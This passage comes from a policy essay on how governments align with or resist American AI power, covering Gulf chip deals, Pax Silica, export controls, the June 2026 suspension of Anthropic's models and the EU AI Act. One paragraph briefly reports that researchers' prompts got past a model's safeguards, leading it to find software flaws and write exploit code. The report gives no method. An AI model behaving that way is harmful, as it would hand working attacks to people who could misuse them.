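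His definition is very broad, though. He counts the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 as bandwagoning because it was overwhelmingly stronger than Iraq, and by that standard almost any popular alliance would qualify. His account is more useful on how a leader should treat its followers. States that it forces to join will desert at the first opportunity, and Napoleon and Hitler both created the coalitions that defeated them by attacking states that had been willing to work with them.

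### Weighing the odds

The political scientist Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), treats alignment as a trade-off. A state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win, but its partner needs it less and can keep more of the gains.

Suppose a state must side with either an AI leader or a challenger. The numbers here are invented. Each chance is the probability that a side wins if the state joins it, and each share is what the state would receive if that side wins.

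| | Chance of winning | State's share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the AI gain: join the challenger** | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| **Before the AI gain: join the leader** | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| **After the AI gain: join the challenger** | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| **After the AI gain: join the leader** | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

The state balances before the gain and bandwagons after it, although the leader offers it no more. The leader could now offer less. Before the gain, the leader would have had to promise a share of about 21% (0.165 divided by 0.8) to win the state over. Afterward, anything above about 6% (0.06 divided by 0.95) is enough.

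The leader also needs the state less after the gain. If one side must win, the leader's chance of winning before the gain was 45% with the state against it and 80% with the state on its side, a difference of 35 percentage points. After the gain, those chances are 80% and 95%, a difference of only 15 points. A state that expects the leader to pull ahead should therefore bargain early.

Staying out becomes more attractive too. Before the gain, neutrality had to be worth more than 0.165 to a state to be better than joining the challenger, but afterward it has to be worth only more than 0.095. A big AI lead could therefore produce bystanders as well as followers, unless the leader can punish states that stay out. Savic and Shirkey call staying out "hiding" when a state recognizes a threat and deliberately does nothing about it.

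In practice, nobody knows the challenger's chance of winning. With the leader's offer worth 0.095, the state should switch to the leader once it thinks that chance has fallen below about 32%. Two similar governments could easily make different choices because one estimates the chance at 25% and the other at 40%.

### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf monarchies come closest to joining the leader for profit. On May 15, 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts. According to news reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own and to bring its rules on sensitive technology closer to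 American ones.

Under American pressure, the Emirati AI company G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese equipment, and by early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned AI company Humain promised not to buy from Huawei. Nvidia agreed in May 2025 to sell Humain a first batch of 18,000 advanced chips, and the American and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership that November.

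The approvals were smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 a year in the reported terms of its deal. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, or 4% of its planned size, were due in 2026.

Walt's account of giving in to a threat explains little of this, because the United States was not threatening either country and both wanted its protection from Iran. Schweller explains the motive better, since both governments want to be rich in AI as well as oil and the United States could give them what they needed. Powell's calculation helps explain the timing. American companies were short of electricity and the Gulf had plenty of energy and money, so both countries could bargain while their contribution was still valuable.

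Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia cut itself off from Chinese AI, however. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Saudi oil company Aramco had already installed a DeepSeek model in its own data center. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the United States has less time to offer credible alternatives as the UAE and other partners increasingly work with China on AI. Both countries have aligned with Washington on chips, which need an American license, but have hedged by also using Chinese models, which they can download.

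The 2026 war with Iran, in which Iranian attacks hit Gulf data centers, has made American protection more valuable to the Gulf states. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in March that the war made the AI partnership with the UAE "even more meaningful," according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

### Deals with older allies

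Britain, Japan and South Korea signed agreements called Technology Prosperity Deals with the United States within six weeks of each other:

| | Signed | Terms | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | September 18, 2025 | Joint work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment at the same time. | Washington suspended the deal in December 2025 because of trade disputes. |
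| **Japan** | October 28, 2025 | Joint work on AI and other technologies. Japan had separately promised $550 billion of investment in return for lower tariffs. | The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a gas power plant in Ohio. |
| **South Korea** | October 29, 2025 | Joint work on AI and other technologies. South Korea also promised $350 billion of investment. Nvidia said two days later that it would supply more than 260,000 chips. | In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs again because South Korea's parliament had not approved the investment. |

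The technology deals require little of the weaker states. The investment promises are much more one-sided, especially Japan's, which lets the United States keep 90% of the profits once a project has recovered its cost. This resembles the unequal exchange in Walt's definition, but Japan agreed to it to avoid higher tariffs, and there is no sign that it did so out of fear of American AI.

All three countries were already American allies, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces against China and North Korea. None changed sides, and their deals look like ordinary alliances on worse terms. AI may still have weakened their position, because an ally that needs American chips and models has more to lose from a quarrel over tariffs. Britain's experience suggests it did, since Washington held up cooperation on AI to get concessions on unrelated matters such as food standards and a tax on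 technology companies.

A test for the coming years would be whether weaker states aligned with the United States accept worse terms as the American lead grows. Powell's calculation predicts that they will, while Schweller's warning about forced partners suggests that they will also look for ways to leave.

### India

In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a technology partnership that included plans for American AI infrastructure in India. By the end of August, the United States had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil, and Modi was in China for the first time in seven years. In February 2026 the two governments agreed on a trade framework that cut the tariff to 18%. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years and to increase trade in AI chips.

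Later that month India joined the American-led Pax Silica group at an AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (Lokmat Times, 2026) quotes Helberg at the summit in its title. American officials worry about India's dependence on Chinese technology, but India had just seen how Washington could use its dependence on the American market as leverage.

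India's policy is best described as hedging. It didn't give up its ties with Russia or its own AI program to join the American group. In January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, so that people could use them without sending data to China. The Carnegie Endowment expects American AI products to compete with Indian ones as well as Chinese ones.

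### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025, and ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The first seven were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Netherlands and the UAE also took part in the launch, and that Taiwan, Canada and the European Union attended as guests. Later members include Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan.

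The number of governments that have signed the declaration is poor evidence that states are taking sides. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that the declaration is nonbinding, so a government can sign it without giving up much. Still, the signatures give the impression of growing bandwagoning, which Helberg has encouraged. According to the same article, he wants an American lead "so steep, so insurmountable" that no competitor can match it. If governments believe him, some will join because they expect America to lead.

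The American promise is weak too. Under the declaration, signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models made no exception for citizens of member countries. Ten more countries signed that month, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU on June 25. They may have decided to join before the order, but it evidently didn't stop them from signing.

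Direct rewards have been modest. In March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund to support the project, or about $10 million per member if shared equally. The most ambitious plan is for a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. As of November 12, the Philippine government had not signed the agreement, but officials expected to do so before the end of the year, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The Philippines already has a defense treaty with the United States and a territorial dispute with China, so it has reasons other than AI to cooperate.

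On November 15, 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up five working groups on matters such as supply chains, the use of AI in key industries and security. They also reaffirmed that they should cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies," which leaves each government free to write its own rules.

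The ten signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Britain was the only European signatory, although the Netherlands, Germany and the EU belong to Pax Silica. The declaration came out of a retreat for founders, so other members may not have been there. But if they stay out, the group's core will lack the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, warns that such arrangements are a danger for Europe. It argues that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage, and that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. Powell's calculation leads to a similar conclusion. The Netherlands could change the odds more than most countries of its size, but it would probably get less in return by negotiating alone than as part of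 a European bloc.

International Intrigue's *Behold Pax Silica* notes that Helberg talks about members being aligned more than allied. That is accurate so far, since members have not promised to defend one another or to stop buying from China. If Washington sent the State Department letter that would bar members from rival initiatives, membership would mean giving those up, and the countries that stayed would be closer to bandwagoning.

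### Chinese models and hardware

China offers a kind of alignment that requires much less commitment. A country can download China's open-weight models without promising Beijing anything, so the spread of these models is weak evidence that states are siding with China.

A state's choice of AI model may reveal little about which power it aligns with. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from the American companies Meta and Google. Less than a month later, Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration a year after that. Singapore used Qwen because the model worked well in the region's languages, but it stayed close to Washington on chips and supply chains.

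Hardware ties a country more closely to its supplier because it needs maintenance, replacement parts and software written for it. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and the government said the project was a private one. Malaysia's data centers depend on American chips, so the government had good reason to avoid appearing to choose Huawei.

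Russia has gone furthest toward China. At the end of 2024 President Putin told his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to work with China on AI. Western sanctions have cut Russia off from the best chips, so it meets Walt's condition of having no good alternative. But Russia turned to China mainly because of the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. China also can't spare many advanced chips while it is short of them itself.

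## Access to chips and models as a means of binding states

A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries depend on American AI has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, whether or not it has signed an agreement. The United States has tried to use this dependence to gain influence, first through rules on chips and then through control over models.

### How access binds

Access binds a state if the supplier offers something the state cannot quickly replace, attaches conditions to it, and can withdraw it if the state breaks them. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing largely on Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. Germany bought so much of its smaller neighbors' farm produce that they could not easily have found other customers. Hirschman argued that a country gains power over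 a trading partner from being able to stop the trade, and that this power grows the harder it is for the partner to trade elsewhere. The supplier may never need to make a threat, because a government that knows what it could lose will often adjust its policy unprompted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing American AI would cost a country $2 billion a month and that replacing it would take 18 months. A cutoff would then cost $36 billion. If the country sees a 25% chance that Washington would carry out a threat, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $9 billion. A fallback that shortened the replacement to six months would lower this limit to $3 billion. The fallback is therefore worth up to $6 billion to a country that expects one such demand, and up to $12 billion to one that expects two. Customers thus have more reason to pay for a fallback when their supplier makes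 frequent threats.

Threats to cut off access also fail if a state expects to lose it whatever it does, because the state then has no reason to accept the supplier's conditions.

Substitutes can end a supplier's influence. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), the policy failed because such software became freely available around the world, and the rules then mainly hurt American companies. Frontier models are easier to control because developers can cut users off. But the journal also notes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving and often need much less hardware.

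Dependence can also be mutual. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by restricted companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which chip and weapons manufacturers need. By mid-November both governments had suspended these measures for a year.

### Three tiers of countries

The most systematic attempt to bind states through chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted the world into three groups:

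| | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **18 close partners** | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Few limits |
| **Most other countries** | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| **Countries under an American arms embargo** | China, Iran, Russia | Almost none |

The cap limited each country in the middle group to computing power equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward it. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. A company in one of these countries that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 chips by 2027. American cloud companies with general approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United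 States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

The rule would also have required companies to get a license to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models to most countries, though open-weight models were exempt.

This was an explicit system of tiered access, with published terms and a reward for cooperating. But it offended allies that were already cooperating with Washington. The middle group included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland and Portugal, which also belong to NATO. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement.

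Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time, starting in the Gulf. The 100,000 chips a year reported for G42 were twice what the rule would ordinarily have allowed the whole UAE over three years.

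Separate deals let Washington ask each country for whatever the United States most wants from it, and no country can cite a published rule to show that it has done enough. This flexibility also makes American promises less believable, because a president can reopen a deal as easily as make one.

### Selling whole systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A buyer that takes the whole package from American suppliers will find it harder to replace any one part. Companies in the program still need licenses for any chips that export rules cover.

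Other measures since then have pulled in different directions:

| | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule on chips for China** | Commerce considers licenses for Nvidia's H200 case by case. Sales to China may not exceed half of American sales, and an outside laboratory must test the chips. | Adopted January 2026 |
| **Remote Access Security Act** | Export controls would also cover foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. | Passed the House in January 2026 |
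| **Draft rule on chip exports worldwide** | According to news reports, buyers of 200,000 chips or more would need their governments to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. | Withdrawn March 2026 |

The China rule fits the logic of binding better than it first appears. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Beijing evidently saw the risk of dependence and urged Chinese companies the next month to avoid the H20. China could refuse the chip because Huawei offered a domestic alternative, which few American allies have.

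### The June 2026 order

Until June 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use its strongest model for cybersecurity. In early April it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

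Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of these countries, based on a Financial Times report that relied on a single source. Twelve of the 14 had been among the close partners in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, so a private company had arrived at nearly the same list of trusted countries as the administration. The other two were India and Switzerland.

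On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in the scheme.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

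*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also reached further than the Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled where companies could send a model's parameters, because it covered even people who only used the model.

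According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could write the same code. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, though Mythos 5 could do much more.

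A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, telling Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both accounts describe a dispute between the American government and an American company.

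### Who lost access and who got it back

Fewer allied bodies lost a tool they were using than the headlines suggested. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were three days old. According to Anthropic, it did not affect Mythos Preview, the model promised to foreign partners on June 2.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the best-known case. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, June 25, 2026) counted it among those cut off. But *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, published on the same site a week earlier, reported that ENISA was only about to meet the company about an offer of access. ENISA therefore probably lost the offer, not access it was already using. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the order's wording covered the institute's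 foreign staff as it did everyone else's.

Access came back in stages:

| | Regained |
|---|---|
| **More than 100 American companies and federal agencies** | Mythos 5, after government approval on June 26 |
| **The public in all countries** | Fable 5, on July 1 |
| **Foreign partners** | Mythos 5 still under discussion when Washington lifted the controls on June 30 |

In return for the US lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also offered the government earlier access to its models and computing power for testing them. Allied governments received no comparable promise.

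The delay for foreign partners shows that access depended on more than the formal controls. The Commerce Department had lifted them on both models, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad. In early July, NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the position of foreign users, including the European Commission, as undefined. After an 18-day shutdown, a company may wait for government approval even when no law requires it.

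### Staged releases after June

The government also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it in late June to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe the restriction more strongly, as a ban on public release, and note that the government later lifted it. Most Americans had to wait for the model as well.

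OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. These limits depend on how far OpenAI trusts a customer, whereas the June order depended on a user's citizenship.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Astra. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and that similar American organizations did get access. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before British ones. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute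 tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies."

The White House dropped the policy in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

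Within four months Britain, one of America's closest allies, lost access to two models, regained one, lost early access to new models for its testers, and regained that too. No British action seems to explain these changes.

### What allied governments did

The British government first responded by asking for an exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that by June 15 British officials were lobbying across the American administration, with little success. Narayan said the order showed why Britain needed AI capability of its own.

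The European Commission complained that US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then negotiated with the White House over access.

In October Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems. He said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems, and he wanted more of this work. Britain has no frontier developer of its own that could take over, so part of its response to the cutoff was to find new uses for the kind of technology it had lost access to.

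Governments have put large sums into AI at home, but the best-known commitments came before the order:

| | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **India** | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for its national AI program | March 2024 |
| **Canada** | C$2 billion for computing | April 2024 |
| **European Union** | €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories | February 2025 |
| **South Korea** | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) proposed for AI in the 2026 budget | November 2025 |
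| **Britain** | £500 million fund for British AI developers | Before June 2026 |

Europe's proposed law also came before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. The Commission published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to keep foreign governments from controlling Europe's access to important AI, in early June. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the wider package as an attempt to depend less on the United States, with methods that Western analysts had long recommended using against China. It adds that the order reinforced European doubts about American reliability. The order therefore gave supporters of the package a better argument.

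### Leverage or a warning

On one reading, the episode showed American leverage. Washington cut off its allies overnight, and they responded by asking for exceptions. No European government publicly threatened to hold back chipmaking machines in return, and the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the cutoff was still in force. Hirschman's theory predicts this response when a supplier has no good substitute.

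The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Leverage means getting another government to do something it would otherwise refuse, and Washington asked its allies for nothing. Only Anthropic made concessions. The EU may also have decided before June 12 to sign Pax Silica. Washington's suspension of its technology deal with Britain in December 2025 is a better example, since Washington wanted specific trade concessions. The events of June showed that the United States can withhold a frontier model, which is necessary for leverage but not sufficient.

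On the other reading, allies learned from the order to look for substitutes. Ministers' statements fit this reading better than their actions do. Their largest investments were already under way, and both Britain and the EU worked hard to get American models back. The models had been public for only three days and were lost for 18, so the loss did little economic damage. A year-long cutoff, after companies had rebuilt their work around a model, would give allies a much stronger reason to look for substitutes.

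Still, a few months is too short a time to judge this reading. European transport ministers agreed to fund Galileo, a satellite navigation system, in March 2002, partly because the American military controlled GPS. Galileo began initial services in December 2016. Anyone who had looked for results after six months would have concluded that Europe accepted its dependence. GPS stayed good enough for Europe to use during those almost 15 years, but a country that takes even three years to replace a frontier model may find that the replacement is obsolete.

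The American government has not decided which effect it wants. Marc Andreessen, an investor who advises the White House, said that one group there wants to spread American AI as widely as possible and another wants to hold back the strongest models, according to NDTV. He favors spreading it and admitted that his side was losing. The two policies undermine each other. The AI Exports Program encourages foreign governments to build their AI entirely on American systems, but the June order gave them a reason to keep using at least one part from a non-American supplier.

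The next cutoff may be easier to impose. The June order also cut off Anthropic's American customers, which gave both the company and the government a reason to end it quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, expected that users would have to prove their citizenship in future. If companies build such checks, Washington could cut off all foreigners, or the citizens of one country, while Americans kept their access. The threat would then be easier to carry out and more useful in a negotiation, and allies would have more reason to prepare for it.

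## Restraining American AI power through rules, standards and institutions

States that can neither match American AI nor do without it can still try to limit what the United States does with its lead. They can regulate American companies, buy from other suppliers, and set up international bodies that Washington doesn't control. Such measures count as soft balancing only if their purpose is to restrain a stronger state. That purpose is often hard to establish, because governments also regulate and subsidize companies for reasons unrelated to American power.

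### The theory and its critics

The political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul set out the idea in 2005, two years after the United States invaded Iraq over the objections of France, Germany and Russia. They wanted to explain why other major powers resisted Washington diplomatically but did not arm or ally against it.

*Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape, 2005) described measures that leave American military superiority alone but "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. States can deny cooperation, as Turkey's parliament did in March 2003 when it refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. They can also work through institutions. France, Germany and Russia opposed a second UN Security Council resolution on Iraq, so the United States went to war without clear UN approval. Economic measures include trading blocs that leave the United States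 out. None of this stopped the invasion, but it made the war harder to fight and to justify. Pape warned that soft balancing could prepare the way for military balancing if the Bush administration kept acting alone.

In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, Paul emphasized limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the UN, that carry an implicit threat of stronger action. He thought China, France, Germany, India and Russia had not balanced militarily because they did not fear that the United States would end their independence. Some of them also had nuclear weapons. His reasoning implies that soft balancing is a suitable response to an AI lead that harms other states but does not threaten their independence.

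Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, objected that scholars were counting almost anything that inconvenienced Washington as soft balancing. They argued that a government may do the same things for ordinary reasons, because it wants economic gains, faces a security problem in its own region, disagrees with a particular American policy, or hopes to win votes at home.

Their best example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that includes Russia, China and Central Asian states. Russian and Chinese leaders used its meetings to call for a world with several centers of power. But the group mostly dealt with border disputes and terrorism, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, its members backed the American war on terror. Russia's arms sales to China shifted military power, but Brooks and Wohlforth think Russia made them mainly to keep its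 weapons factories running. They found no evidence that fear of American power drove any of the cases they studied.

They also explain how to recognize the real thing. Soft balancing is something a state would not do if the United States were less powerful. It has to do more than express disapproval, and governments should be willing to give up other things they value for it. From this one can derive a test with three parts:

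1. The act aims at American power, and not just at a policy or a product.
2. It costs the United States something, by making its power harder to keep or use.
3. Local interests, such as jobs or public safety, do not explain it on their own.

The second part must be applied carefully to AI, because a rule that burdens an American company does not always burden the American state. A rule that made OpenAI guard its models better against theft would be expensive for OpenAI but would help the United States stay ahead of China.

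### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, explain their abilities and limits to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could do widespread harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations could do such harm. Releasing such a model's parameters openly does not exempt its developer, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

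The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The rules affect American companies most because those companies build most of the leading models, but there is little sign that this was the aim. Chinese companies also received requests for information, and the law covers the French company Mistral as well. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for such models with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers. They would be unlikely to have tried this if they had wanted to use the law against American power, since those rules applied mostly to American companies.

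The burden on American companies has been small so far. On August 29 the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety and security and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

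The Commission also has few people for the work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the whole AI Office has about 125.

Washington can also delay the EU's testing of American models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission could respond by keeping an untested model off the European market, but Europeans would then lose access to it, as they did in June.

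American officials have attacked Europe's digital rules as excessive and discriminatory against American companies. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in Europe's digital rules.

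The EU did delay parts of the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets out the changes, which took effect on July 27, 2026:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties on general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices** | August 2027 | August 2028 |

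American pressure does not explain this pattern well. A concession to Washington would probably have helped the developers of frontier models most, yet their duties stayed in force. The Commission had proposed the delay five days before Lutnick made his offer. Europeans also had their own reasons to want a delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause. American threats may have strengthened the case for delay, but nobody can tell by how much.

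Consumer protection therefore describes the AI Act best, if the term includes protecting the public from dangerous models. The law has changed some of what American companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply, though Meta refused. The Commission's spokesman says companies have had to give regulators information, but he would not say what. Since OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests before the law required any, it is hard to know what they would have done without it. The American government has not changed its AI policy in response to the law.

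### European suppliers

Governments can also weaken a dominant supplier by buying from others. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies about 15%.

European fears of an American "kill switch" predate the June 2026 order. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that he then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. In January 2026 the French government told its departments to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027, and the armed forces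 ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

These decisions come closer to soft balancing than the AI Act does. The court would have had little reason to leave Microsoft if Washington could not use American companies to enforce its sanctions. The French decisions have the same motive, but they also bring work to French companies, so industrial policy would explain much of them even if France trusted Washington completely.

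The cost to the United States is tiny. In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for cloud services that foreign governments could not easily control, worth up to €180 million over six years. That is up to €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of the European cloud market, which Synergy estimated at €61 billion in 2024. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judged that as of early 2026 government preferences for local suppliers over American ones were still "more a risk than a reality." The cloud law that the Commission proposed in June could change this if it altered what public bodies across the EU buy.

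Fear of losing European customers has nevertheless led American companies to offer better terms. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with staff and management in the EU. But both companies are still subject to American law, so these concessions take little power away from the American government. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

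Industrial policy is the best description of this case for now, although Europeans do want to escape American control. They are also mainly trying to protect themselves. A French ministry that uses Mistral is harder for Washington to coerce, but using Mistral does not restrain how the United States uses AI against anyone else.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue where governments discuss AI governance. The panel has 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese. It publishes a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but it cannot inspect models or impose binding rules on governments.

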